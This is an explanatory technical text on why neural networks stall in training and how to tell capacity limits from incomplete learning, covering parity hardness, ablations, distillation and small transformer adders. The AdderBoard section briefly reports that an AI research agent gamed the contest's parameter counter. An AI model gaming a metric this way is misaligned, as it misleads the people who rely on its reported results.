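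Adding a second layer removes this guarantee. Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2025), in *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, studied networks in which each hidden unit receives a separate part of the input. For ReLU units, they calculated a threshold of 2.65 random labels per weight. They then trained networks of 1,000 to 4,000 weights by gradient descent, for up to 100,000 passes through the data. Training began to fail at clearly fewer labels per weight than this threshold, and the change from success to failure sharpened as the networks grew. Between the point where training fails and the threshold, solutions exist but gradient descent doesn't find them, so a stall there is due to incomplete learning.

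The calculation uses methods from statistical physics and one unproved assumption. It applies to infinitely wide networks, while the simulated ones had 100 hidden units. Still, experiments with more ordinary networks also show that the amount stored depends on the training method. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured the largest training set that a network could fit perfectly. They checked that every run had settled at a minimum of the loss, so the failures weren't due to stopping early. Gradient descent on small random batches fitted more examples than gradient descent on the full dataset. Both methods used the same architectures, so the lower result must understate what those architectures can hold.

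Short training can make one architecture appear to have less capacity than another. Allen-Zhu and Li found that the architectures of the Llama and Mistral language models stored 1.3 times less than GPT-2's after 100 exposures to each fact, but the difference had almost disappeared after 1,000. They traced the difference to the gated feed-forward network in Llama and Mistral, which is harder to train. Gates made recurrent networks easier to train, but they don't help in every architecture.

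A low reading may also come from a bottleneck that has little to do with the number of weights. Tan and colleagues attached a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights, to a frozen model with random weights. The adapter stored 0.71 bits per parameter. It stored 3.23 after they added one trainable number that multiplied the model's output scores. Without that multiplier, the scores were so small that the model could not give any token a probability above about 2%, whatever the adapter had learned.

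Hand-built weights provide some evidence that training doesn't fall far short of a network's capacity. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes a way to set a feed-forward network's weights by hand so that storage grows with size at the same rate as in trained networks. If no construction achieves a faster rate, trained networks probably fall short of capacity only by a constant factor.

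### Recognizing a storage limit in practice

The best sign of a storage limit is that the total amount of information a network stores stops rising as the training set grows. At that point, further training should add little, and doubling the number of parameters should roughly double the total.

In ordinary language models, rare facts are the most likely to be missing. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions of varying obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although smaller models have been catching up quickly on reasoning benchmarks. A storage limit would produce this pattern, but so could a shortage of exposures, since models store facts less efficiently when those facts appear less often in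 training. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for rare topics and notes that separating the two explanations would take controlled pretraining experiments.

A model that is close to full also learns slowly. Song and Ye found that the number of passes needed to memorize random labels was about 12 × e^(11.1f), where f is the share of the model's measured capacity that the labels would fill. By this formula, a model needs about 37 passes to fill a tenth of its capacity and about 3,100 to fill half. A flat curve may therefore reflect slow learning even when the model has plenty of room left, and training for much longer may be the only way to find out.

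In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) found that when a model is trained on more facts than it can hold, its accuracy on facts drops below what its capacity would allow, especially if some facts are much more common than others. Removing some of the training data helps. These models combine a capacity limit with incomplete learning, as did the transformers that learned a shortcut from graphs beyond their limit.

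Wrong answers alone are poor evidence that a model has run out of room, because it may have stored a fact but fail to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could reproduce 95% to 98% of the facts when given the text that originally came before them, but without a chain of thought they failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts when asked directly. The test somewhat exaggerates this gap, because a fact counted as stored if the model reproduced it from either of two prompts, but as known only if the model could answer all four questions about it. Thinking before answering still recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly, so recalling those facts did not require more storage.

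Ruling out a storage limit in a stalled model is easier than proving one, because a measured capacity is a lower bound. A task that needs far fewer bits than that will fit. The transformers that stalled on eight-bit parity in Altabaa and colleagues' experiments had roughly three million weights. Even at 0.785 bits per weight, they could store over two million bits, and the task needs only 256.

A stalled model also has capacity left if it stores more when given more to learn. *Capacity Matters* (2025) describes a transformer that learned only 46,811 of 50,000 entries in a dataset. When trained on 100,000 entries, it learned 86,776, so it had not been full the first time. The reason for the earlier shortfall is unclear.

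For most real tasks, nobody knows how many bits a model has to store. Counting the bits in the answers overestimates the number if a rule connects them. Song and Ye found that some transformers learned division modulo a prime almost perfectly, even though Song and Ye estimated that these models were slightly too small to store the training answers. For ordinary text, researchers usually estimate the effect of size from the model-size term of a scaling law instead.

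A network with enough storage may still be unable to compute the answer. A single attention head can fit 14 of the 16 ways to label the four two-bit strings, so it would usually pass a random-label test. The two labelings it cannot fit are parity and its opposite.

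## Why does training miss solutions that exist?

Gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss, so a model can stall even though a good setting of its weights exists. Depending on the cause, some stalls end with more training, others need a new random seed or different feedback, and a few would continue through any realistic amount of training.

### Flat regions, saddle points and local optima

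The size of a step is proportional to the slope, so the weights hardly move where the loss is nearly flat. One such place is a saddle point, where the slope is zero although the loss still falls in some directions. Take a network with two weights, u and v, that outputs u × v, and suppose the correct output is 1. The loss is (1 − uv)², and its slopes are

−2v(1 − uv) for u, and −2u(1 − uv) for v

Both gradients are zero at u = v = 0, although u = v = 1 gives a perfect answer. If training starts at u = v = 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.01, the loss stays above 0.8 for about 290 steps and then falls to 0.01 over the next 110. Someone who stopped at step 250 would see an almost flat curve and might conclude that the network had reached its limit.

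A completely flat region is worse, because gradient descent has no direction to follow. This happens when a network's activation function is constant over some range. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues studied a simple problem of this kind and solved it efficiently with a different update rule, so the obstacle was the gradient rather than the architecture.

The loss can also be steep in some directions and shallow in others. Training at a learning rate low enough for the steep directions is then very slow along the shallow ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compared two architectures that could both encode the same curve made of straight segments, and one took far longer to train. Rescaling the problem to even out the slopes sped up training by orders of magnitude.

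At a local optimum, every small change to the weights raises the loss, although a better setting exists further away. More training doesn't help, but another seed or noisier steps might. Local optima may explain why Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues could fit more examples when each training step used a small random batch than when it used the full dataset. Both methods had reached a minimum of the loss, so the full-dataset runs had probably reached worse minima.

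### Gradients that barely depend on the target

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a different explanation for their network's failures to learn parity, which is whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of d bits is odd or even. The gradient is almost the same for all 2ᵈ possible subsets, so it gives little information about which one is correct.

To see why, write h(x) for the correct answer to input x (+1 or −1) and p(x) for the network's output. Let g(x) be the rate at which the output changes when one particular weight changes. With the loss ½(p − h)², the slope for that weight is

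E[p(x) g(x)] − E[h(x) g(x)]

where E is the average over all inputs. The first term is the same whatever the target is. Only the second depends on the hidden subset, and it measures the correlation between h and g. Parities of two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated with each other. A single function g cannot correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated functions, because the squares of all those correlations add up to at most E[g²]. The average squared correlation over the 2ᵈ possible targets is therefore at most E[g²]/2ᵈ. Adding up over all the weights gives

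variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/2ᵈ

where G² is the sum of E[g²] over all the weights.

At 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically no larger than G/32,768. A batch of B examples adds a sampling error of roughly G/√B, so reducing the error to G/32,768 would take a batch of about a billion examples. The bound holds for any architecture, so a wider or deeper network would face the same problem.

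Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that each training example is a linear equation about the hidden subset, so Gaussian elimination can find the subset from a number of examples proportional to d. For 30 bits, 40 random examples are nearly always enough. Both capacity and data are sufficient, so the stall is a clear case of incomplete learning.

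More detailed feedback can restore the missing information. In another experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, each input was a set of k images, each showing a line that sloped up or down. The label gave only whether the number of downward slopes was odd or even. Networks trained on this label alone for 20,000 steps learned much more slowly than networks that also received the correct answer for each image and trained for 2,500 steps. When k was large enough, the networks trained on the label alone made no progress.

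### Why a hard class can contain easy members

The variance bound is an average over all possible targets, so it doesn't show that any particular parity is hard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the problem is not difficult if the subset is known in advance. Similarly, older theorems show only that for each learning method of a certain kind, some parity is hard, and which one may depend on the method. No single function can be hard for every method, because one method is to output that function. A stalled model has usually failed on one fixed task, so a theorem about the worst member of a class may not apply.

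Shoshani and Shamir closed part of this gap. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained from Gaussian starting weights by gradient descent with a little random noise. They proved that, for any fixed parity of enough bits, the number of steps needed for meaningful progress grows exponentially with the number of bits, even though the network can express the solution. The gradient is tiny because a hidden unit with random weights is almost uncorrelated with parity. For 100 bits, the typical correlation is below 0.00001.

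Like many such results, the theorem applies only to long inputs. With 10,000 steps, a noise level of 0.01 and the narrowest network known to be sufficient, it covers the parity of a whole string only if the string has at least about 1,100 bits. In experiments, training already becomes difficult at a few dozen bits.

The result also depends on the starting weights. If all of a unit's weights are equal in size, its correlation with the parity of 100 bits is about 0.04, thousands of times higher. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) uses this fact to prove that a two-layer ReLU network whose weights start close to +1 or −1 learns the parity of the whole string perfectly, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the string's length. A developer who had tried only Gaussian starting weights might have mistaken the stall for a capacity limit.

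A hardness argument can also fail because it assumes the wrong kind of solution. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) had a transformer memorize the links of a large graph in which many separate paths lead out from one root. Given the end of a path, the model had to write out the path from the root. To get the first step right, it had to trace the whole path back before writing anything. If the model stored the links as a lookup table, learning to chain the lookups should take time exponential in the length of the path.

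The transformer learned the task anyway, even for endpoints whose full paths were not in the training data. It had arranged its internal vectors to reflect distances in the graph, including between points that never appeared together in training, so it could use those distances instead of a long chain of lookups. The exponential estimate may well be right for lookup tables, but the model had found a different solution.

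### Sharp and isolated solutions

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) gives the main theory of why parity is hard for transformers to learn. It shows that tiny changes to the weights ruin any transformer that computes a function with high average sensitivity, such as parity.

The argument depends on layer normalization, a step that subtracts the mean from a vector and divides by its spread. Each input bit has only a small influence on an attention average over n positions, of the order of 1/n. To let every single bit flip the answer, the model has to amplify these small differences, and it can do so by dividing by a very small spread. Hahn and Rofin proved that

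C × (average squared amplification) ≥ as(f)/√(n log n) − H/n

where as(f) is the average sensitivity, H is the number of attention heads and C depends on the size of the weights. For parity, the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n. As strings get longer, either the weights or the amplification must therefore grow. For majority, the right-hand side doesn't grow.

A model that amplifies tiny differences also amplifies tiny errors in its weights. Suppose a wide enough transformer outputs exactly +1 or −1, and someone nudges its weights in a random direction. Hahn and Rofin show that on very long strings, the average squared change in the output is at least as(f)/n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with width. For parity this bound is close to 1, the same change as replacing every answer with an uninformative 0. So a model's weights can be extremely close to a solution while its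 answers are no better than guesses. Gradient descent could easily step over such a solution, and the loss nearby gives little sign that it exists.

In the experiments, the loss around trained models became steeper with input length for parity but not for majority. The effect disappears when the model can write out intermediate steps, because each running result depends on only two bits, the previous result and the next input bit. However, in the theorem, the input length goes to infinity before the nudge size goes to zero, so at any given length, a small enough nudge may do no harm.

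Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, looked at how much of the space of possible weights computes a given function. They count the strings with zero sensitivity, where flipping any one bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parity has none. If the weights are random and the spread can be arbitrarily small, a transformer with L layers and width D almost surely has at least

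N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

such strings at every sufficiently large length N. The weights that compute parity at all lengths therefore have zero volume, so random starting weights have no chance of landing on them.

Kövér and colleagues call such functions provably unlearnable, a stronger claim than the theorem supports, because gradient descent can reach sets with zero volume. In the two-weight example above, the solutions form the curve uv = 1, which has no area, yet training gets arbitrarily close to it. The theorem also covers the function that returns the first bit, because every string is sensitive to that bit. But every model that Kövér and colleagues trained on this function, with 100-bit strings, learned it perfectly.

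The theorem's "sufficiently large" lengths can also be quite long. With four layers and a width of 256, the number of zero-sensitivity strings given by the formula exceeds the total number of strings until N reaches about 200.

In practice, developers add a small number to the spread to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues proved that, with this addition, no transformer with bounded weights can compute any non-constant function at every input length with a fixed margin of confidence. This is a true capacity limit, but it rules out even returning the first bit of the input, so it has little bearing on inputs of ordinary length.

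Volume may be more useful for estimating how much data a model needs. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra et al., 2026) analyzes a learner that draws random weights until one setting fits the training examples. The larger the share of settings that compute the target, the fewer examples this learner needs to generalize. For checking balanced brackets, the paper's bound on the number of examples grows with depth times width, while a bound based on counting the weights would grow with depth times width squared. But the paper reports no experiments, and its bound doesn't limit how long the search takes. The search could take longer than the age of the universe, so the result doesn't show that gradient descent would succeed.

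### Numerical precision

Rounding can also stop training. Many models are trained in bfloat16, a format with two to three significant digits. Just above 1, the numbers it can represent are 0.0078 apart, so adding an update of 0.001 to a weight of 1 changes nothing. Developers usually avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights.

Rounding can also hide the signal in a gradient. For strings of 48 bits, the variance bound implies that the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden subset is typically at most G/2²⁴, and 1/2²⁴ is about the relative rounding error of a 32-bit floating-point number. At that length or longer, even unlimited data would probably not help a network trained with 32-bit arithmetic.

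The formal versions of these hardness results often use rounding too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a proof that gradient-based methods need exponentially many steps. The proof assumes that each gradient contains an arbitrary error far smaller than machine precision. Shoshani and Shamir note that such an error can be adversarial, so the proof doesn't directly apply to ordinary gradient descent. Their own theorem assumes random noise instead.

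If a model uses low precision both in training and when it runs, the rounding is part of the architecture and may create a capacity limit. If only training uses low precision, the shortfall is incomplete learning, and repeating the training run at higher precision is a simple rescue experiment.

### Seven theories compared with trained models

Altabaa and colleagues provide the broadest check of whether theory predicts what transformers learn. They worked out whether each of 19 tasks is "easy" or "hard" under each of seven theories, proving the missing results themselves, and compared the predictions with experiments. Six of the theories concern expressivity. The seventh, Hahn and Rofin's sensitivity theory, concerns learnability and applies to only nine of the tasks.

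| Theory | How it simplifies a transformer | Correct predictions for small models tested at their training length |
|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | Can count, but cannot look things up by content | 16 of 19 |
| Star-free | Each head attends to one position and sees only earlier text | 15 of 19 |
| AC⁰ | Each head attends to one position anywhere in the text | 12 of 19 |
| BAPO | Little information can pass from earlier text to later text | 12 of 19 |
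| TC⁰ | Fixed number of rounds of counting and comparing | 10 of 19 |
| MPC | Limited messages between positions, unlimited computation at each | 10 of 19 |
| Sensitivity | Hard if average sensitivity grows in proportion to length | 6 of 9 |

The main experiment trained a four-layer transformer of width 256 on inputs of size 8 to 256, using 256 to 65,536 training examples. Every run had 2,048 steps. A task counted as easy if any run passed at input size 256.

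Predictions of "hard" were right in 34 of 40 cases, and predictions of "easy" in 47 of 83. When models trained on inputs up to size 32 were tested on sizes up to 256, "hard" was right in 27 of 34 cases and "easy" in 33 of 68. For the five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off, "hard" was right in 38 of 40 cases and "easy" in 11 of 69.

This difference arises partly because most tasks turned out to be hard. Calling every task hard would have been right on 15 of the 17 tasks for the pretrained models, so 38 of 40 is only slightly better. In the main experiment, the same guess would have been right on only 11 of 19, so the "hard" predictions there were informative.

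"Easy" predictions fail more often than "hard" ones because some come from hand-built weights that training may never find, and others mean only that the theory doesn't rule the task out. The six wrong "hard" predictions in the main experiment came from theories that leave out something attention can do. Three of those predictions were that transformers couldn't compute majority, because the theories behind them don't let a head average over many positions.

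The pretrained models also failed at majority and at looking up an item by its position, both of which the small transformers learned at every size. The pretrained models are far larger and presumably have a similar architecture, so lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation. Their training may never have rewarded solving these tasks in one pass, and the way they split text into tokens may also matter. All five models are well behind the best ones available in December 2026.

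A task can be graded "easy" even when few training runs succeed. In one task, the model had to learn the parity of two or three hidden positions. With two positions, there are 28 possible pairs in a string of 8 bits and 32,640 in a string of 256. Success became rare as strings grew, as the variance argument would suggest. From 64 bits on, at most one of the 25 runs at each size succeeded. The task still counted as easy, which is right for a question about capacity but would mislead anyone planning a single training run.

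### Three failures that look like incomplete learning

Altabaa and colleagues attribute several failures to learning rather than expressivity. The evidence is strongest for parity at length 8, where the models did little better than chance even on their training data.

The input was just the eight bits, and the loss counted only the answer at the last bit, after the model had seen the whole string. A lookup table with 256 entries would therefore solve the task completely. Extra symbols or more required outputs would have made the task bigger.

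The model needs only nine entries, one for each possible share of ones from 0/8 to 8/8. One attention head can compute this share, as in Hsu's construction, and the feed-forward network then has to output "even" or "odd" for each value. The network has 1,024 hidden units in every layer, far more than this requires, and values an eighth apart are easy to distinguish even in bfloat16. Since a solution exists, the failure at length 8 is incomplete learning.

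It is less clear why training missed the solution. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that the sensitivity theory comes closest to explaining it, but its theorems concern very long strings. The variance bound is also weak at this length, since it allows a signal as large as G/16. Each run presented every string about 2,048 times, which seems plenty, but all runs used the same learning rate and number of steps. A few longer runs with other learning rates would test whether those settings were the problem, and would take little compute.

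The models added binary numbers successfully only when the inputs were small. On larger inputs, accuracy varied widely between seeds and improved with more training examples. Both are good signs of incomplete learning, although they don't show that the architecture could reach a perfect score. Altabaa and colleagues also mention that other researchers got transformers to add by changing how the models encode positions. That result is weaker evidence of incomplete learning because it involved changing the architecture.

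In the third task, the model received a list of links in a graph and had to output whether a particular link was on the list. It failed when training supplied only the final answer. When training also labeled every link as a match or not, the model passed at every size except 128, where the best seed scored 87% of the way from chance to perfect.

The change in training seems to have fixed the failure, but the input changed too. To label each link as the model read it, Altabaa and colleagues had to put the question before the list. The model could then compare each link with the question immediately, instead of searching the list afterwards. They acknowledge both changes, but they don't report a run with the question first and only the final answer labeled, which would separate their effects. A transformer could probably handle the original order by using one layer to gather the two ends of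 each link and another to search for a match. Incomplete learning is therefore the more likely explanation, although the experiment doesn't rule out a capacity limit.

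## What do changes to the architecture or the training reveal?

To find out why a model stalled, researchers can change its architecture or its training and then retrain it. Changing only the architecture is called an ablation, which literally means removing a part, though researchers also use the word for resizing or replacing one. In a rescue experiment, they change only the training. They might use a new optimizer (the rule that turns slopes into weight updates), different starting weights, a curriculum that controls the order and mix of examples, or a teacher model whose answers the student learns to imitate.

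If changing only the training makes a stalled model succeed, this proves that the original failure was due to incomplete learning. Architectural changes are less conclusive. If a larger model succeeds where a smaller one failed, the smaller one may still have had the capacity, since size also affects how easily gradient descent finds a solution. Likewise, if a model fails after researchers remove a part, it may have needed that part to represent the solution, or only to learn it.

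### Why a larger network can succeed where a smaller one fails

The exclusive-or problem, or XOR, is parity for two bits. With inputs of +1 or −1, the output should be positive if the two inputs are equal and negative if they differ. Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, studied a network with k ReLU units that add to the output and k that subtract from it:

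output = ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(wₖ·x) − ReLU(u₁·x) − … − ReLU(uₖ·x)

Two units of each sign (k = 2) are enough to distinguish equal inputs from unequal ones. With w₁ = (1, 1), w₂ = (−1, −1), u₁ = (1, −1) and u₂ = (−1, 1), the output is 2 for equal inputs and −2 for unequal ones. Yet at this size, gradient descent from random starting weights provably fails with probability at least 0.75.

The failure occurs because a ReLU unit receives no gradient from an input for which it outputs zero. Since (1, 1) and (−1, −1) point in opposite directions, each adding unit starts active on exactly one of them. Training then pushes the unit further towards that input, and the two unequal inputs can't push it back because they are at right angles to that input. If both adding units start on the same side, which happens half the time, no unit can ever make the output positive for the other input. The subtracting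 units have the same problem half the time, so both groups start well only a quarter of the time.

With k units of each sign, the probability that at least one group misses an input is

1 − (1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ)²

This is 0.75 for k = 2 and about 4 in 10¹⁵ for k = 50. In the experiments, a network with k = 50 learned the function.

The larger network succeeds because it has more random starting points, most of which the final solution doesn't need. Someone who compared the two sizes might well conclude, wrongly, that four hidden units are too few. Trying ten random seeds wouldn't reliably correct the mistake, because there is at least a 5% chance that all ten would fail. Starting the two units of each group in opposite directions should remove the obstacle without adding any units.

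### Deeper networks that trained worse

Extra size can also make training harder. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained plain image classifiers of different depths on CIFAR10. The 56-layer network had a higher error than the 20-layer one on both the training images and new ones. Overfitting can't explain the higher training error, and neither can a capacity limit, because a 56-layer network can copy the 20-layer network's weights and use the other 36 layers to pass their input on unchanged.

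On ImageNet, the plain 34-layer network also did worse than the 18-layer one, with an error on held-out images of 28.54% compared with 27.94%. Training for three times as many steps didn't solve the problem. Kaiming He and colleagues checked that the gradients weren't vanishing as they passed back through the layers, and guessed that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly.

Their remedy was the residual connection, which adds the input x of a block of layers to the block's output F(x):

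y = F(x) + x

A block can now pass its input on unchanged if its weights are zero. The error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.03% with no extra parameters, while the 18-layer network's error hardly changed. On CIFAR10, test error now fell with depth, from 8.75% at 20 layers to 6.97% at 56.

Residual connections change the architecture, so this was an ablation, and its success doesn't show what the plain network could have done. The argument about copied layers proves that the plain 56-layer network could have matched the training error of the 20-layer one. Neither the argument nor the experiment shows whether it could also have matched the residual network.

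### Learning from a teacher

In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the scores that a trained teacher gives to every possible answer, instead of learning only which answer is correct. Ba and Caruana (2013) used distillation in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* to test whether networks with one hidden layer perform worse than deeper ones because they lack capacity. Their teacher, an ensemble of nine deep networks, had an error rate of 18.5% at identifying speech sounds in TIMIT, a collection of recordings.

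| Network | Parameters | Error when trained on correct labels | Error when taught by the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | about 12 million | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | about 180 million | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| Three hidden layers | about 12 million | 21.9% | not tested |
| Convolutional layer and three hidden layers | about 13 million | 19.5% | not tested |

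The students were trained on the same recordings as the networks trained on labels, but the smaller student slightly outperformed the three-layer network with a similar number of parameters. Its extra linear layer sped up training, but multiplying two weight matrices together turns it back into an ordinary network with one hidden layer. The result therefore shows that the original architecture can perform this well.

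An ablation that varies only network size can mislead. When the networks were trained with labels alone, going from 8,000 to 400,000 units increased the error slightly. A researcher who ran only that comparison would have seen the error stay at around 23% and might have concluded that no network with one hidden layer could do better.

The method worked less well on images. Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) tested it on CIFAR10 in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, using students with about as many parameters as their teachers. When trained on labels, a network with one convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filters across the image) was 84.6% accurate, compared with 92.8% for the best deep network. Teaching made such networks more accurate, but still less accurate than the deep ones. Urban and colleagues conclude that the depth is necessary,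 although they acknowledge that a failed student may simply have been trained poorly.

A student model can fail to copy even a teacher of its own size. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave both models the same 20-layer architecture, so the student could have matched the teacher exactly by learning the same weights. After 300 passes through the training images, the student chose the same answer as the teacher on 79.0% of them. After 5,000 passes, this rose only to 83.3%. Switching to Adam, an optimizer that scales the step for each weight separately, made the match worse.

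They then moved the student's starting weights part of the way towards the teacher's final weights:

starting weights = λ × (teacher's weights) + (1 − λ) × (random weights)

With λ at 0.25 or below, the student converged to a solution that disagreed with the teacher on many images. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. This method is impractical for training because it requires the solution in advance, but it clearly shows that the starting point was the obstacle and that the rest of the training set-up worked.

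This weakens the evidence that shallow networks lack the capacity for CIFAR10, because distillation can fail to find a solution that certainly exists. Some of that evidence remains, though, since the students that Stanton and colleagues trained made different predictions from their teachers but were sometimes more accurate, whereas the shallow students lost accuracy.

*ALTA* is a framework that compiles programs into transformer weights, which proves that a transformer can run them. When ordinary training failed to find the algorithm, adding supervision on the program's intermediate steps was sometimes enough for the model to learn it. Other failures pointed to the architecture, for example to the type of positional encoding. In some cases, changing the optimizer is enough for a model to learn the task. *What Transformers Learn When They Solve Majority* reports that, in the smallest model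 able to compute majority, Adam reliably finds a solution and plain stochastic gradient descent fails.

### Ruling out causes one at a time

When no change to the architecture or training helps, researchers can still try to rule out explanations. In *Data-Driven Learnability Transition of Measurement-Induced Entanglement*, Qian and Wang (2025) did this for a problem in quantum physics. They simulated random circuits on up to 24 qubits, measured all but two of the qubits, and trained a small transformer to predict the state of the remaining two from the results. Their measure of uncertainty, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and about 1.39 for a model that has learned nothing, rose to roughly 1.39 as the circuits got deeper.

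In one study of models trained on circuits of varying depth, researchers tested capacity by training models of fifteen sizes, from about 10,000 to 12.6 million parameters. The largest model was never the best. To test optimization, they trained for 2,000 passes instead of the usual 500. Uncertainty on the training data fell nearly to zero, even for deep circuits, but uncertainty on new data didn't improve. A recurrent network and a plain feed-forward network began to fail at about the same circuit depth as the transformer, and another loss function gave the same pattern.

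Qian and Wang conclude that the models fail to generalize for a physical reason. Beyond a certain circuit depth, the data needed seems to grow exponentially with the number of qubits. For the deepest circuits this is an extrapolation, because the estimated requirement exceeds the most data they tried.

The evidence on optimization is convincing, since a stuck optimizer wouldn't fit the training data, but the evidence on capacity is weaker because the network may have memorized its 250,000 measurement results. The larger models did worse because they overfitted, so the experiment can't show whether more data would require a larger model. Qian and Wang also found that a standard method of describing the quantum state on an ordinary computer starts to need exponentially more computing resources at about the same circuit depth. A small network may therefore be unable to represent the answer,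 in which case there is a capacity limit that the experiment had too little data to reveal.

### Testing a published capacity verdict

Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, trained networks to add two numbers modulo P and found that the networks failed to generalize when P was below 23. This is surprising because a smaller modulus would seem to make the task easier. They call the failure "capacity collapse" and attribute it to a lack of room in the embedding, the list of numbers the network learns for each input.

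Acharya and Dhakal varied the modulus from 11 to 97, along with ε, a small constant in the optimizer's update rule. In a separate sweep they varied the size of the embedding, and networks failed when it was small compared with the modulus. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a capacity limit caused the failures at small moduli, since an embedding with enough room for 97 numbers should have plenty for 17. They also suggest that random starting weights may blur the patterns needed for small moduli, but that would be a problem with learning rather than capacity.

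In fact, a network of this kind can do the task with an embedding of size one. Their networks had two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. Let each number's embedding be the number itself, so that the first layer can compute the sum s = a + b. Then set the weights so that

r = s − P × [ReLU(s − P + 1) − ReLU(s − P)]

score for answer c = 2cr − c²

The bracket is 0 if s is less than P and 1 otherwise, so r is the remainder. The score equals r² − (c − r)², which is highest when c = r. For 9 + 12 modulo 17, the sum is 21, the remainder is 4, and the answers 3, 4 and 5 score 15, 16 and 15. This calculation uses three units in the first hidden layer and one in the second, assuming the layers have the usual constant terms. The same weights work for any P, so the failures with small embeddings weren't due to a capacity limit either.

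Scarce data is a plausible alternative explanation for the small moduli. There are 289 pairs of numbers modulo 17, compared with 9,409 modulo 97. Acharya and Dhakal neither report nor vary the share of pairs they used for training. If it was half, the network trained on 144 examples for P = 17 and 4,704 for P = 97. Their criterion for success, more than 99% accuracy on the held-out pairs, would also be stricter for small moduli. If 60 pairs were held out, for example, a single error would miss it.

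Training on a larger share of the pairs at P = 17 would be an easy test. If the network then generalized, the original failure would have been estimation error. With 90% of the pairs in training, only 29 would remain for testing, so the experiment would need many random splits.

### The smallest transformer that can add

AdderBoard, a contest run by Papailiopoulos, compares what small transformers can represent with what they can learn through training. Entrants try to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 test pairs. They can set the weights by hand or train them with a general-purpose method. The model must contain an attention layer and write the answer one digit at a time, and the code around it may not do any of the addition.

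The contest began when Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest adder they could, and they produced models with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Several participants later noticed that accuracy dropped sharply below about 800 parameters, as it might at a capacity limit. By April 2026, however, the contest's table listed a trained 62-parameter model that made no errors. The drop may still have been a true limit of the earlier designs, because the later ones used different architectures.

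The best model with hand-set weights in the same table had 10 parameters. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports that an AI research agent has since designed a 5-parameter adder that passed all 10,010 of the contest's checks, in a run that took eight minutes and cost $1.05. In its next session, the agent gamed the parameter counter, so a low count alone doesn't prove that a model is small.

The difference in parameter count between hand-set and trained adders doesn't measure incomplete learning, because their architectures differ. Zarechnev (2026), in *MicroAdder*, trained an adder with 57 parameters and compared it with hand-set ones of 36 to 40, calling the 1.43-fold difference a "discoverability gap". Against the 10-parameter hand-set model, the ratio would be 5.7. The rules also don't count fixed positional encodings, so a designer can build part of the solution into them without raising the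 parameter count. Training the 10-parameter design from random weights would be a fairer test, since any failure would then be due to learning.

Zarechnev also provides something close to a rescue. Sums with long chains of carries, such as 9,999,999,999 + 1, are very rare among random pairs. With 75 parameters and a curriculum in which 30% of the examples involved many carries, about one seed in ten learned to add. Zarechnev then raised the share to 80% and reduced it on a fixed schedule, and all three seeds succeeded. If the success rate had still been one in ten, the chance of this would have been one in a thousand. The second model had 74 parameters because Zarechnev had also forced two of the original ones to be equal. The 75-parameter model can therefore do everything the 74-parameter one can, so its failed seeds were cases of incomplete learning.

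Zarechnev also infers that detecting carries requires two hidden units in the feed-forward network, because a version with one failed. A failed run can't establish that. The 5-parameter adder handles carries with a sigmoid gate, which may do what two units of another kind would do, but its architecture is different, so it doesn't show whether Zarechnev is right.

### Unequal tuning and simultaneous changes

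An ablation is fair only if each variant gets suitable training settings. A learning rate chosen for one architecture may be poor for another, and the comparison then measures the quality of the tuning. Researchers should therefore use the same procedure to choose settings for every variant, rather than the same settings. Collins and colleagues did this for recurrent networks, and Urban and colleagues ran a separate automatic search for each type of student model. Qian and Wang, however, describe a single starting learning rate for models that differ more than a thousandfold in size, so their largest models might do somewhat better with another one.

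Models trained to add show how much the training settings can matter. Zarechnev's 74-parameter model needed a weight decay that changed during training, and it trained for 120,000 steps. The 57-parameter model learned with constant weight decay in 60,000 steps. Someone who trained both models with constant weight decay for 60,000 steps might have concluded that the larger one couldn't add.

Changing several properties at once also makes it hard to tell which one affected the result. Adding layers to a network, for example, increases its depth, number of parameters and computation, and lengthens the path that gradients travel. The residual experiment is unusually informative because the plain and residual networks had the same depth, width and number of parameters.

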